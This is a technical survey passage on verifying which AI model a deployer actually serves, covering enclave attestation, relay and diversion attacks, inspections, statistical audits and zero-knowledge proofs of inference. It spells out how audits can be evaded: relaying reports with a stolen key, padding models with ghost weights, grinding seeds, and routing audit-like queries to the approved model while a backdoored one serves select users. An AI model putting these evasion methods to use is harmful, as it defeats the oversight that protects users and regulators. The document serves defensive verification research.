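A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, serves hosts that can't or won't sign for their machines. Its members check who controls a server and record the chip ID in a shared registry, and a majority must approve each addition. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the only checks in operation were by human witnesses, and the registry had no public search function.

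| Proposal | What it links | Whom the verifier must trust besides the chip vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's POE | A platform ID to a named owner | Whoever signs the endorsement |
| AMD's cloud keys | A signing key to a registered cloud company | The cloud company |
| TEE Anchor | A chip ID to an organisation | That organisation |
| DCEA | An enclave's report to a TPM in a cloud data centre | The cloud company and the TPM |
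| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A chip ID to a place and provider | The alliance's witnesses and voters |

The Ritual employee also compared what the big clouds offered in early 2026. Microsoft and Amazon provided signed evidence that a machine was in their cloud. Google did not do this for ordinary virtual machines protected by Intel's or AMD's technology, but was reportedly working on it. By July, Intel had released tools for making and checking its endorsements.

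A verifier can also estimate a chip's location by timing its answer to a cryptographic challenge. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes time $t$, the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light. An answer within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen timing servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Such a network could show which country a chip is in, but it can't distinguish a cloud company's data centre from the deployer's own building across the road. A copied key could also answer from anywhere within range.

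### Redirected connections

Even if the right machine exists and has the right owner, the user may be connected to a different machine. "Attested TLS" adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol that most secure connections use. Research published in 2026 found two ways to defeat attested TLS.

In a diversion attack, someone who controls the network and has an attestation key from any machine redirects the user to that machine. Usama and Peg (2026) attribute this to the lack of an ordinary certificate identifying the server and to the omission of the server's name from the measurement. A machine in another data centre can therefore pass the check. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar reports such attacks on an Intel protocol and a draft internet standard.

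In a relay attack, the attacker presents a genuine report from someone else's enclave, or from an enclave it isn't using to answer. The deployer could do this as follows:

1. It runs A in an approved enclave and obtains the enclave's secret key, $sk_E$, for example with an interposer.
2. A user connects to an ordinary server running B and sends a nonce, $r$.
3. The deployer passes $r$ to the enclave, which returns a genuine report containing $r$ and the hash of its public key, $pk_E$.
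4. The deployer forwards the report and uses $sk_E$ to complete the connection to B.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection during the connection's setup. None of the seven prevented relays. One of them was the combination of a public key and a nonce described earlier for AMD's reports.

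*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) recommends attesting after the connection is established. The two ends then share a secret, from which each can derive a value $x$ unique to the connection, and the enclave puts $H(x \,\|\, r)$ in its report. In a relay, the user and the enclave have separate connections to the deployer, so their values of $x$ differ and the check fails. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this method, but a formal proof was still in progress.

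The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. One affected vendor, Privasys, switched to the later check in September 2026. Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp.

An owner's certificate stops diversions to machines outside the owner's fleet, because their chip IDs don't match. It offers less protection against relays, because the genuine report can come from a certified machine. Sakurai argues that it still helps, because the attacker needs a secret key, which would be hard to extract from a machine in a guarded building. This argument doesn't cover keys leaked through faulty software. Sardar and colleagues add that keys can be predictable, and cite a flaw that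 made some AMD processors return poorly random numbers while reporting success. A verifier should therefore require both the owner's certificate and attestation after the connection is established.

### When the deployer rents the machine

Suppose the deployer rents virtual machines from a cloud company that won't help it cheat, so it can't attack the servers. If the deployer runs B on its own machine instead, that machine's chip ID won't match the cloud company's certificate, so the certificate is real evidence of who holds the machine.

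Its value depends on $c$, the probability that a deployer running B could still get a valid report with the cloud company's certificate, for example by bribing an employee. If an honest deployer running A always gets one, then

$$\text{new odds of A} = \text{old odds of A} \times \frac{1}{c}$$

Suppose the verifier starts 80% confident that A is running, which is odds of 4 to 1. If $c$ is 5%, the odds rise to 80 to 1, or about 99% confidence. These numbers are illustrative and don't account for flaws in the approved software.

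The reason to expect $c$ to be low is mostly commercial. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested party that would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This argument is less convincing if the cloud company has invested in the deployer, and doesn't apply if the cloud company is the deployer. A government could also secretly compel the cloud company to cooperate, which matters to a verifier in another country.

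An ownership certificate also doesn't show that nobody has opened the server, so the verifier relies on the cloud company's guards and access records for that. A deployer that rents a whole physical server may also control the hypervisor, and an ownership certificate alone won't reveal a malicious hypervisor. DCEA's version for such servers measures the hypervisor as well.

### When the deployer owns the machine

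A deployer that owns its machines can sign its own endorsements whether it runs A or B, so $c$ is 1 in the formula and the odds don't change. The endorsement is truthful, since the machine belongs to the deployer, but the deployer is also the party that might open it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the endorsing organisation's machines.

A self-signed list of chip IDs is still useful as an inventory. Inspectors can compare it with the servers in the racks, and users can report any ID that isn't on the list.

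The deployer could get stronger evidence by putting its servers in a building run by an independent host. The deployer would still own the machines and operate them remotely, while the host would control the doors, supervise repairs and sign the endorsements. Intel's format allows the signer and the named owner to be different organisations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that smaller hosting companies could sign on equal terms with the large clouds.

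The host should receive the servers directly from the manufacturer. Otherwise the deployer could copy a server's attestation key before delivery and use it after the host has signed the endorsement. Resetting an Intel server on arrival would help, because a report made with the old key would show the old platform ID. Sakurai leaves resettable IDs to future work, so TEE Anchor is weaker against copied keys.

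Hosting is practical for a company under a regulator's order if the regulator approves the host and the company can't easily replace it. A state is less likely to put sensitive computers under a foreign host's control, and a domestic host might have to obey the state.

### Seals and inspections

If the machines stay in the deployer's building, inspectors can seal them and return to see whether anyone has broken the seals. The sealed enclosure has to cover the processor, the memory and the wires between them, because a seal on the processor alone would not reveal an interposer on those wires. Inspectors also have to replace the seals after repairs and stop accepting a server's keys if they find its seal broken.

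Ansari argues that equipment used to verify compliance should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, instead of trying to make it impossible. This seems sensible against a state that can spend years on an attack. But inspectors would find a broken seal only at their next visit, and B may have been answering users for months by then.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a stronger design, in which opening the enclosure destroys the chip. It rates the feasibility of such tamper-proof chips as medium and estimates that they are one to five years away. Some versions could be fitted to existing chips if inspectors had temporary access.

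Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now. The same paper cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. The framework's designers say that level isn't yet feasible. Inspectors can therefore make ordinary visits today, but they may not yet be able to reliably expose a determined owner.

Random checks can also miss a copied key. Suppose the deployer has 10,000 sealed servers and opens one to copy its attestation key. If inspectors check the seals on 100 servers at random, they have a 1% chance of checking the opened one.

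Verifiers could make a copied key less useful by pooling the chip IDs that users see. If one chip seems to answer far more questions than a single server could handle, someone has probably copied its key. To serve half its users from B without standing out, the deployer would need keys from roughly half its servers. Inspectors who then checked just ten at random would find a broken seal with probability

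$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 99.9\%$$

This works against widespread use of B, such as selling a cheaper model under A's name. But a deployer that wants to influence a few important users needs only one key, so inspectors would have to check nearly every seal.

### Chips designed for verification

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips keep records for inspectors. As Ansari describes it, firmware on the chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors would sample chips and check their logs against records of how the developer trained the model. To protect secret weights, both sides could run the checks on a neutral cluster they both trust.

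Shavit focused mainly on rules for training, but a similar log could help show whether the deployer is running A or B. If a chip recorded a hash of the weights it was using to answer questions, running B would leave a hash that doesn't match A's, and the deployer would have to explain the mismatch. Unlike a signature log, this record would cover B even if the deployer never signed it, provided the deployer couldn't tamper with the chip's firmware.

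Three years later, Ansari still considers this idea to be at the research stage, partly because nobody has developed protocols that are both efficient and provably secure. *Attestable Audits* has since shown that an ordinary enclave can link a weight hash to each answer, but this doesn't protect against an owner who attacks the hardware.

Another design, FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It would monitor the chip's instructions and data and produce verifiable records of its work. If someone broke in, it would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years.

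The studies rate the main options as follows:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Ansari |
| Chip identity verification | High feasibility, 1–3 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Chip location by signal timing | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Ansari |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium feasibility, 1–5 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
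| Enclaves on AI chips strong enough for regulation | Needs research and development | Ansari |
| Weight-snapshot logs and proof of training | Needs research and development | Ansari |
| Guarantee processor | Needs research and development | Ansari |

Ansari's rating for enclaves is partly out of date. It rests on sources reporting that protected mode doesn't work across several GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight protected GPUs in 2026. Existing enclaves still don't withstand a hostile owner, which is the other reason for a low rating. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

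Ansari cites an estimate that chips that measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that external devices could oversee existing chips in the meantime. An inspectorate could design these devices itself and so depend less on the chip vendor, but the devices would also need protection from the deployer between inspections.

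### The same model run by rival operators

A verifier can also do without a trusted machine if several competing operators run A. The user sends the same question to more than one of them and compares the answers. As *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains, one honest operator is enough to show that something is wrong. Differing answers don't show which operator changed the model, so an auditor would have to run A independently to find out.

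Sending every question twice roughly doubles the cost, but a sample may be enough. Suppose a user sends a random fraction $p$ of its questions to a second, honest operator, and the deployer's use of B changes a fraction $q$ of its answers. After $n$ questions, the chance of at least one disagreement is

$$1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 1%, it takes about 30,000 questions to reach 95%. This assumes that the deployer can't tell which questions the user will compare, and that honest operators always agree, which requires them to use the same settings and random choices. Small rounding differences, like those that changed quantized files, can also change a model's answer.

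Rival operators are a good option for open weights, which anyone can run. If the weights are secret, each additional operator gives someone another place to steal them from. A laboratory could encrypt A before sending it to its competitors, but those competitors could use forged reports to unlock the weights, just as a bank could.

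## Checking the served model from outside

Comparing rival operators only works if several companies run model A. An auditor with its own copy of A can instead compare the deployer's answers with that copy's. If the weights are secret, the deployer can attach a mathematical proof that its answers came from A. These methods are meant to work without trusting the deployer's hardware, so a stolen attestation key shouldn't help the deployer.

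### Statistical tests

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. B's probabilities differ from A's, so its answers should differ on average, even if no single answer looks wrong.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well an auditor can detect a provider that swaps in a cheaper model. In many of the experiments, the substitute was a quantized copy of the original model.

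| Test | What it detected | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | Different models (about 98% accuracy in earlier work) | Quantized copies (49–52%, no better than guessing) |
| Ask the model what it is | The model's family | Its size and precision; models with instructions to give another name |
| Compare samples of text | Some quantized copies of large models | Quantized copies of smaller models; a copy that gave only 20% of the answers |
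| Compare benchmark scores | Clear losses of ability | Quantized copies; providers that recognise the test questions |
| Compare token probabilities | Quantized copies and small version changes | Providers that hide the probabilities or recognise an audit |

To compare samples of text, the auditor collects answers $x$ from A and $y$ from the service, and computes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

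where $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The result is close to zero if both sets of answers come from the same model. But a reputable provider of the right model can also get a high value, because its serving software differs from the auditor's.

Benchmarks were no better at detecting quantization. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. Token probabilities gave the strongest evidence, but the auditor needs A's weights to compute the expected values. In March 2025, several providers, including Anthropic and AWS, did not give users these probabilities.

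Cai and colleagues favoured enclaves because the other methods either missed small changes or depended on the provider's cooperation. In their test, an enclave reduced a busy server's throughput by less than 3%. The WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks came later, and the preference for enclaves now makes sense mainly when the deployer rents its machines from an independent cloud company. A deployer that owns its servers may be able to forge a perfect attestation report, but it still has to answer users, and an auditor can test those answers.

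The tests have also improved. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tackles the problem that honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, usually without documenting them. It works in three steps:

1. The auditor runs each answer through A and calculates how surprising it is:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative log of the probability A assigned to token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the expected mean and variance of $s_t$ if A had generated the text.

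2. It chooses the temperature that brings the total of these scores closest to zero. This removes most differences that affect every answer, such as an unusual setting.
3. It counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute gave 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one case, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, running on the developer's own platform with default settings, the test never caught a 10% substitution and caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

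*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models more cheaply, using single-token answers. For example, a model asked for a random number gives some numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ from model to model.

A carefully made B is harder to detect than most of these substitutes. Lamerton and Roger's models behaved almost exactly like the originals in everyday chats, so 200 ordinary questions would probably reveal nothing. A deployer can also have A answer any query that looks like an audit.

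### Repeating a random sample of requests

An auditor can also check individual answers by running the same requests through A on a machine it trusts. The auditor needs A's weights, the full prompts, including any hidden system prompt, and the deployer's settings. As with rival operators, a random sample can be enough. If 1% of requests go to B and the auditor rechecks 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on how many requests the service handles, so 300 are enough even at a billion requests a day. If the deployer uses B for only one request in 10,000, the auditor has to recheck about 30,000 for the same chance.

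This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every answer from B on rechecking. If it recognises only half of them, 300 checks give a 78% chance instead of 95%. B may also give the same answer as A to most questions, and rechecking those answers doesn't reveal B. A backdoored B might differ from A in only one conversation in a million, which would be too rare for any practical sample to detect.

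The calculation also assumes that the deployer can't tell which requests the auditor will check. An auditor that sends its own questions from a known account can't rely on this. It is safer to select from real users' requests after the deployer has answered them, although those users have to agree to share their conversations. The auditor should sample important people's requests separately if it suspects that B serves only a few of them.

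The check takes little compute, but the auditor has to keep a copy of A, and a developer with secret weights may refuse to provide one.

### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines can give different answers even when both run A. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and put 100 questions to several services and their own machines, and the answers never matched exactly. *LLM-42* (2026) traces such differences to floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding, but $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

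The auditor can avoid this by running A on the prompt and the deployer's answer together in a single pass, called prefill. A assigns a probability to every token the deployer sent, so an early mismatch doesn't affect the later comparisons. Prefill also handles all the tokens in parallel, which makes it well suited to verification, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

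A shared random seed makes the check stricter. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the deployer's tokens with those a trusted copy of the signed model would draw from the same seed. Even a plausible token is suspicious if the seed should have produced another, so the deployer has very little freedom. This adds no overhead for the deployer. But the deployer shouldn't choose the seed, because it could try many seeds until the signed model's draws matched a substitute's output.

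The deployer could also remove the rounding differences by using a serving method such as LLM-42, which checks tokens by recomputing them in a fixed order before sending them to the user. An auditor that used the same order could then demand an exact match. Otherwise, the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a deployer can try to keep B's deviations within that tolerance.

A user can also check the arithmetic without repeating it. Suppose a server multiplies a list of numbers $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and returns $v$. The user keeps a secret random list $e$ and the product $e^{\mathsf T}W$, and checks whether

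$$e^{\mathsf T} v = (e^{\mathsf T} W)\,x$$

This takes far less work than computing $Wx$, and a server that doesn't know $e$ is very unlikely to pass with a wrong $v$. *Maverick* (2026) uses stored projections of this kind to check a model with about 400 gigabytes of weights, while the user's computer stores only 3.3 gigabytes. The server does no extra work. But someone with A's weights has to prepare the projections, and if the deployer prepares them from B, a server running B will pass the checks.

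### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the deployer show that an answer follows from certain weights without revealing them. The deployer first publishes a commitment $C$, a short string that fixes the weights $W$ but doesn't disclose them. After answering prompt $x$ with $y$, using random seed $r$, it produces a proof that

$$\text{there is a } W \text{ such that } C \text{ commits to } W \text{ and } y = F(W, x, r)$$

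where $F$ is the model's published architecture, written as an exact function. The verifier needs only the proof, the commitment, the prompt, the seed and the answer.

To make the proof, the deployer writes the whole computation as equations between whole numbers. It then combines them into a claim about one enormous sum, for example that a polynomial $g$ adds up to $S$ over all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ zeros and ones. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, relies on a standard method called sumcheck, which lets the verifier check such a claim without adding up the terms:

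1. The prover sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$, which should equal the sum with the first variable left open. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = S$.
2. The verifier picks a random number $\rho_1$. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum, with the first variable set to $\rho_1$, equals $g_1(\rho_1)$.
3. They repeat this for each variable. After $n$ rounds only one value of $g$ is left, and the verifier checks it against the prover's commitments.

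If the original claim is false, the prover must send a false polynomial at some stage. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so checking the polynomial at a random number will almost certainly show that it is false. In practice, the prover derives the random numbers by hashing its earlier messages, so the finished proof is a file anyone can check later.

Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one inference with zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the VerInf system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick.

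In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers built with colleagues from universities and other companies. At its full rate, FlashProve can process 1,000 tokens on the same model in about nine seconds. The table compares it with Solberg's system, using figures from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

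| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (44 per second) |
| Cost compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
| Size of proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
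| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

This overhead is practical for an audit but too high for every answer from a busy service. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many conversations contain. By default, its proof covers only one generated token. An optional check covers the whole reply but accepts some tokens other than the model's first choice, which gives a deployer more room to alter the answer.

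Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position. A deployer that wants to produce exact proofs afterwards therefore has to serve the whole-number version of A, which may be slightly worse. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had 8.3% higher perplexity than the original, and the two versions ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions.

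Sable covers every generated token and the random draws, but its proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable is meant for open weights.

Researchers are also trying faster proofs that cover only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the deployer commit to all the model's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveal a random selection. The verifier checks these in about 12 milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of the model's layers, and its largest test was a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model. If B differs from A in one row of weights, as in Liu and Tsai's attack, a small sample may easily miss it. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove answers from ordinary floating-point services, but the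 method took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the zero-knowledge argument is unfinished.

### What the commitment has to match

A deployer that chooses what to commit to can defeat even a perfect proof system by computing $C$ from B, because every proof about B will then verify. The body that approved A therefore has to compute the commitment itself, or check that the deployer computed it correctly from A. This is straightforward for Sable, because a fixed program converts A to whole numbers and anyone with A can recompute the commitment. A commitment that hides the weights also contains secret random values, so the approving body would need to see or generate them.

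Gong, Liu and Li (2026) show in *Hollow-LLM Attack* how a provider can pass off a small model as a large one when nobody outside the provider has checked the weights. The provider declares a large model but fills it with a smaller one, plus "ghost weights" that do almost nothing. It commits to these weights, answers users with the compute the small model needs, and can still produce valid proofs for the large architecture.

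A simple example shows how a layer can do nothing. A standard layer adds two terms to its input $X$:

$$X' = X + H\,W_O + \varphi\,W_2$$

Here $H$ and $\varphi$ are the outputs of the attention step and the first half of the feed-forward step, and $W_O$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices. If both matrices are zero, $X' = X$. A provider could insert 32 such layers into a 32-layer model and declare 64 layers, but skip the new ones when answering users. Gong and colleagues also widen a model by repeating its internal values several times. The declared model then performs the same calculation on every copy, but the provider has to perform it only once.

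The proof system works correctly in this attack, because the answer follows from the committed weights. But it doesn't prove how much computation the provider did or how capable the model is. Gong and colleagues note that prices and regulations may depend on a model's declared size, so a provider could profit from exaggerating it.

Their attack applies to private weights that the verifier can't compare with a reference. If the approving body computed $C$ from A, the deployer can't substitute a hollow model, because its weights would not match the commitment. If a regulator has approved only an architecture and a parameter count, the deployer can disguise a smaller B as the approved model and prove every answer.

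### Proving only selected requests

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, reduce the cost by asking for proof of only a few answers. In their system:

1. The deployer publishes a hash of A's full-precision weights.
2. With each answer, it sends the user a hash of the logits, the raw scores from which the model calculated its token probabilities. It keeps the record needed for an audit, about 1 kilobyte per token.
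3. An auditor sends requests while posing as an ordinary user. After it receives an answer, it reveals itself and asks for proof.
4. The deployer runs full-precision A with the same choice of tokens, and proves how far the recorded probabilities were from A's.

The proof reports the distances between the two sets of probabilities, so rounding differences don't make it fail. For Llama-3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest use. That share rose to 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% when the much smaller Llama-3-8B took its place.

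The auditor rejects an answer if too many of its steps have large distances. With a strict threshold, this caught between 42% and 99% of the answers from smaller models, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from 8-bit copies. Even a low rate is enough over many requests. If the deployer cheats on a fraction $\alpha$ of requests and the auditor recognises a fraction $d$ of the bad answers, then a 95% chance of catching at least one requires

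$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1 - \alpha d)}$$

audited requests. For $\alpha = 10\%$ and $d = 1\%$, this is about 3,000. The threshold has to avoid false alarms too. Guo and colleagues estimate that it would wrongly reject fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, but they had to extrapolate, since they saw no false alarms in a few thousand requests.

Keeping the records slowed an honest service by no more than 1%. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, which matters little if audits are rare.

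Guo and colleagues describe IMMACULATE as independent of trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its "proofs" in an Intel TDX enclave. A deployer that owns the machine could forge those too. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the enclave, but the prototype's reference calculation uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to prove in zero knowledge.

IMMACULATE also assumes that the deployer wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. This fits a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model. A deployer that wants covert influence might use B on far fewer requests and spend more on hiding it. In the published algorithm the server draws its own random seed, so such a deployer could run A alongside B and try different seeds until one produced B's wording from A's probabilities, at least for short answers. Guo and colleagues exclude attackers who accept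 extra costs.

A state could afford those costs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to govern AI systems in use and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Signed answers

A deployer can sign its answers much more cheaply than it can prove them. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes adding a signature to the responses of existing AI services. The service hashes the user's request and the complete answer, then signs both hashes together. For an answer that arrives in pieces, it computes a chain

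$$c_0 = H(\text{request}), \qquad c_i = H\big(c_{i-1} \,\|\, H(i \,\|\, \text{piece}_i)\big)$$

and signs the last value. The user can then tell if someone between the user and the service has changed, removed or reordered a piece.

This would help against the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues audited. If Google signed Gemini's answers and users checked for Google's key, a reseller could not pass off another model's answers as Gemini's. Like the signed records in Sharif's draft, this doesn't help when the deployer runs B. Guan says that AEX does not prove which weights produced an answer, and that a dishonest signer can sign false relations.

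Signed answers are still useful when combined with recomputation. If an auditor finds an answer that A would almost never give, the deployer can't easily claim that the user invented it. The signed record should also include the random seed and settings to make the comparison with A conclusive.
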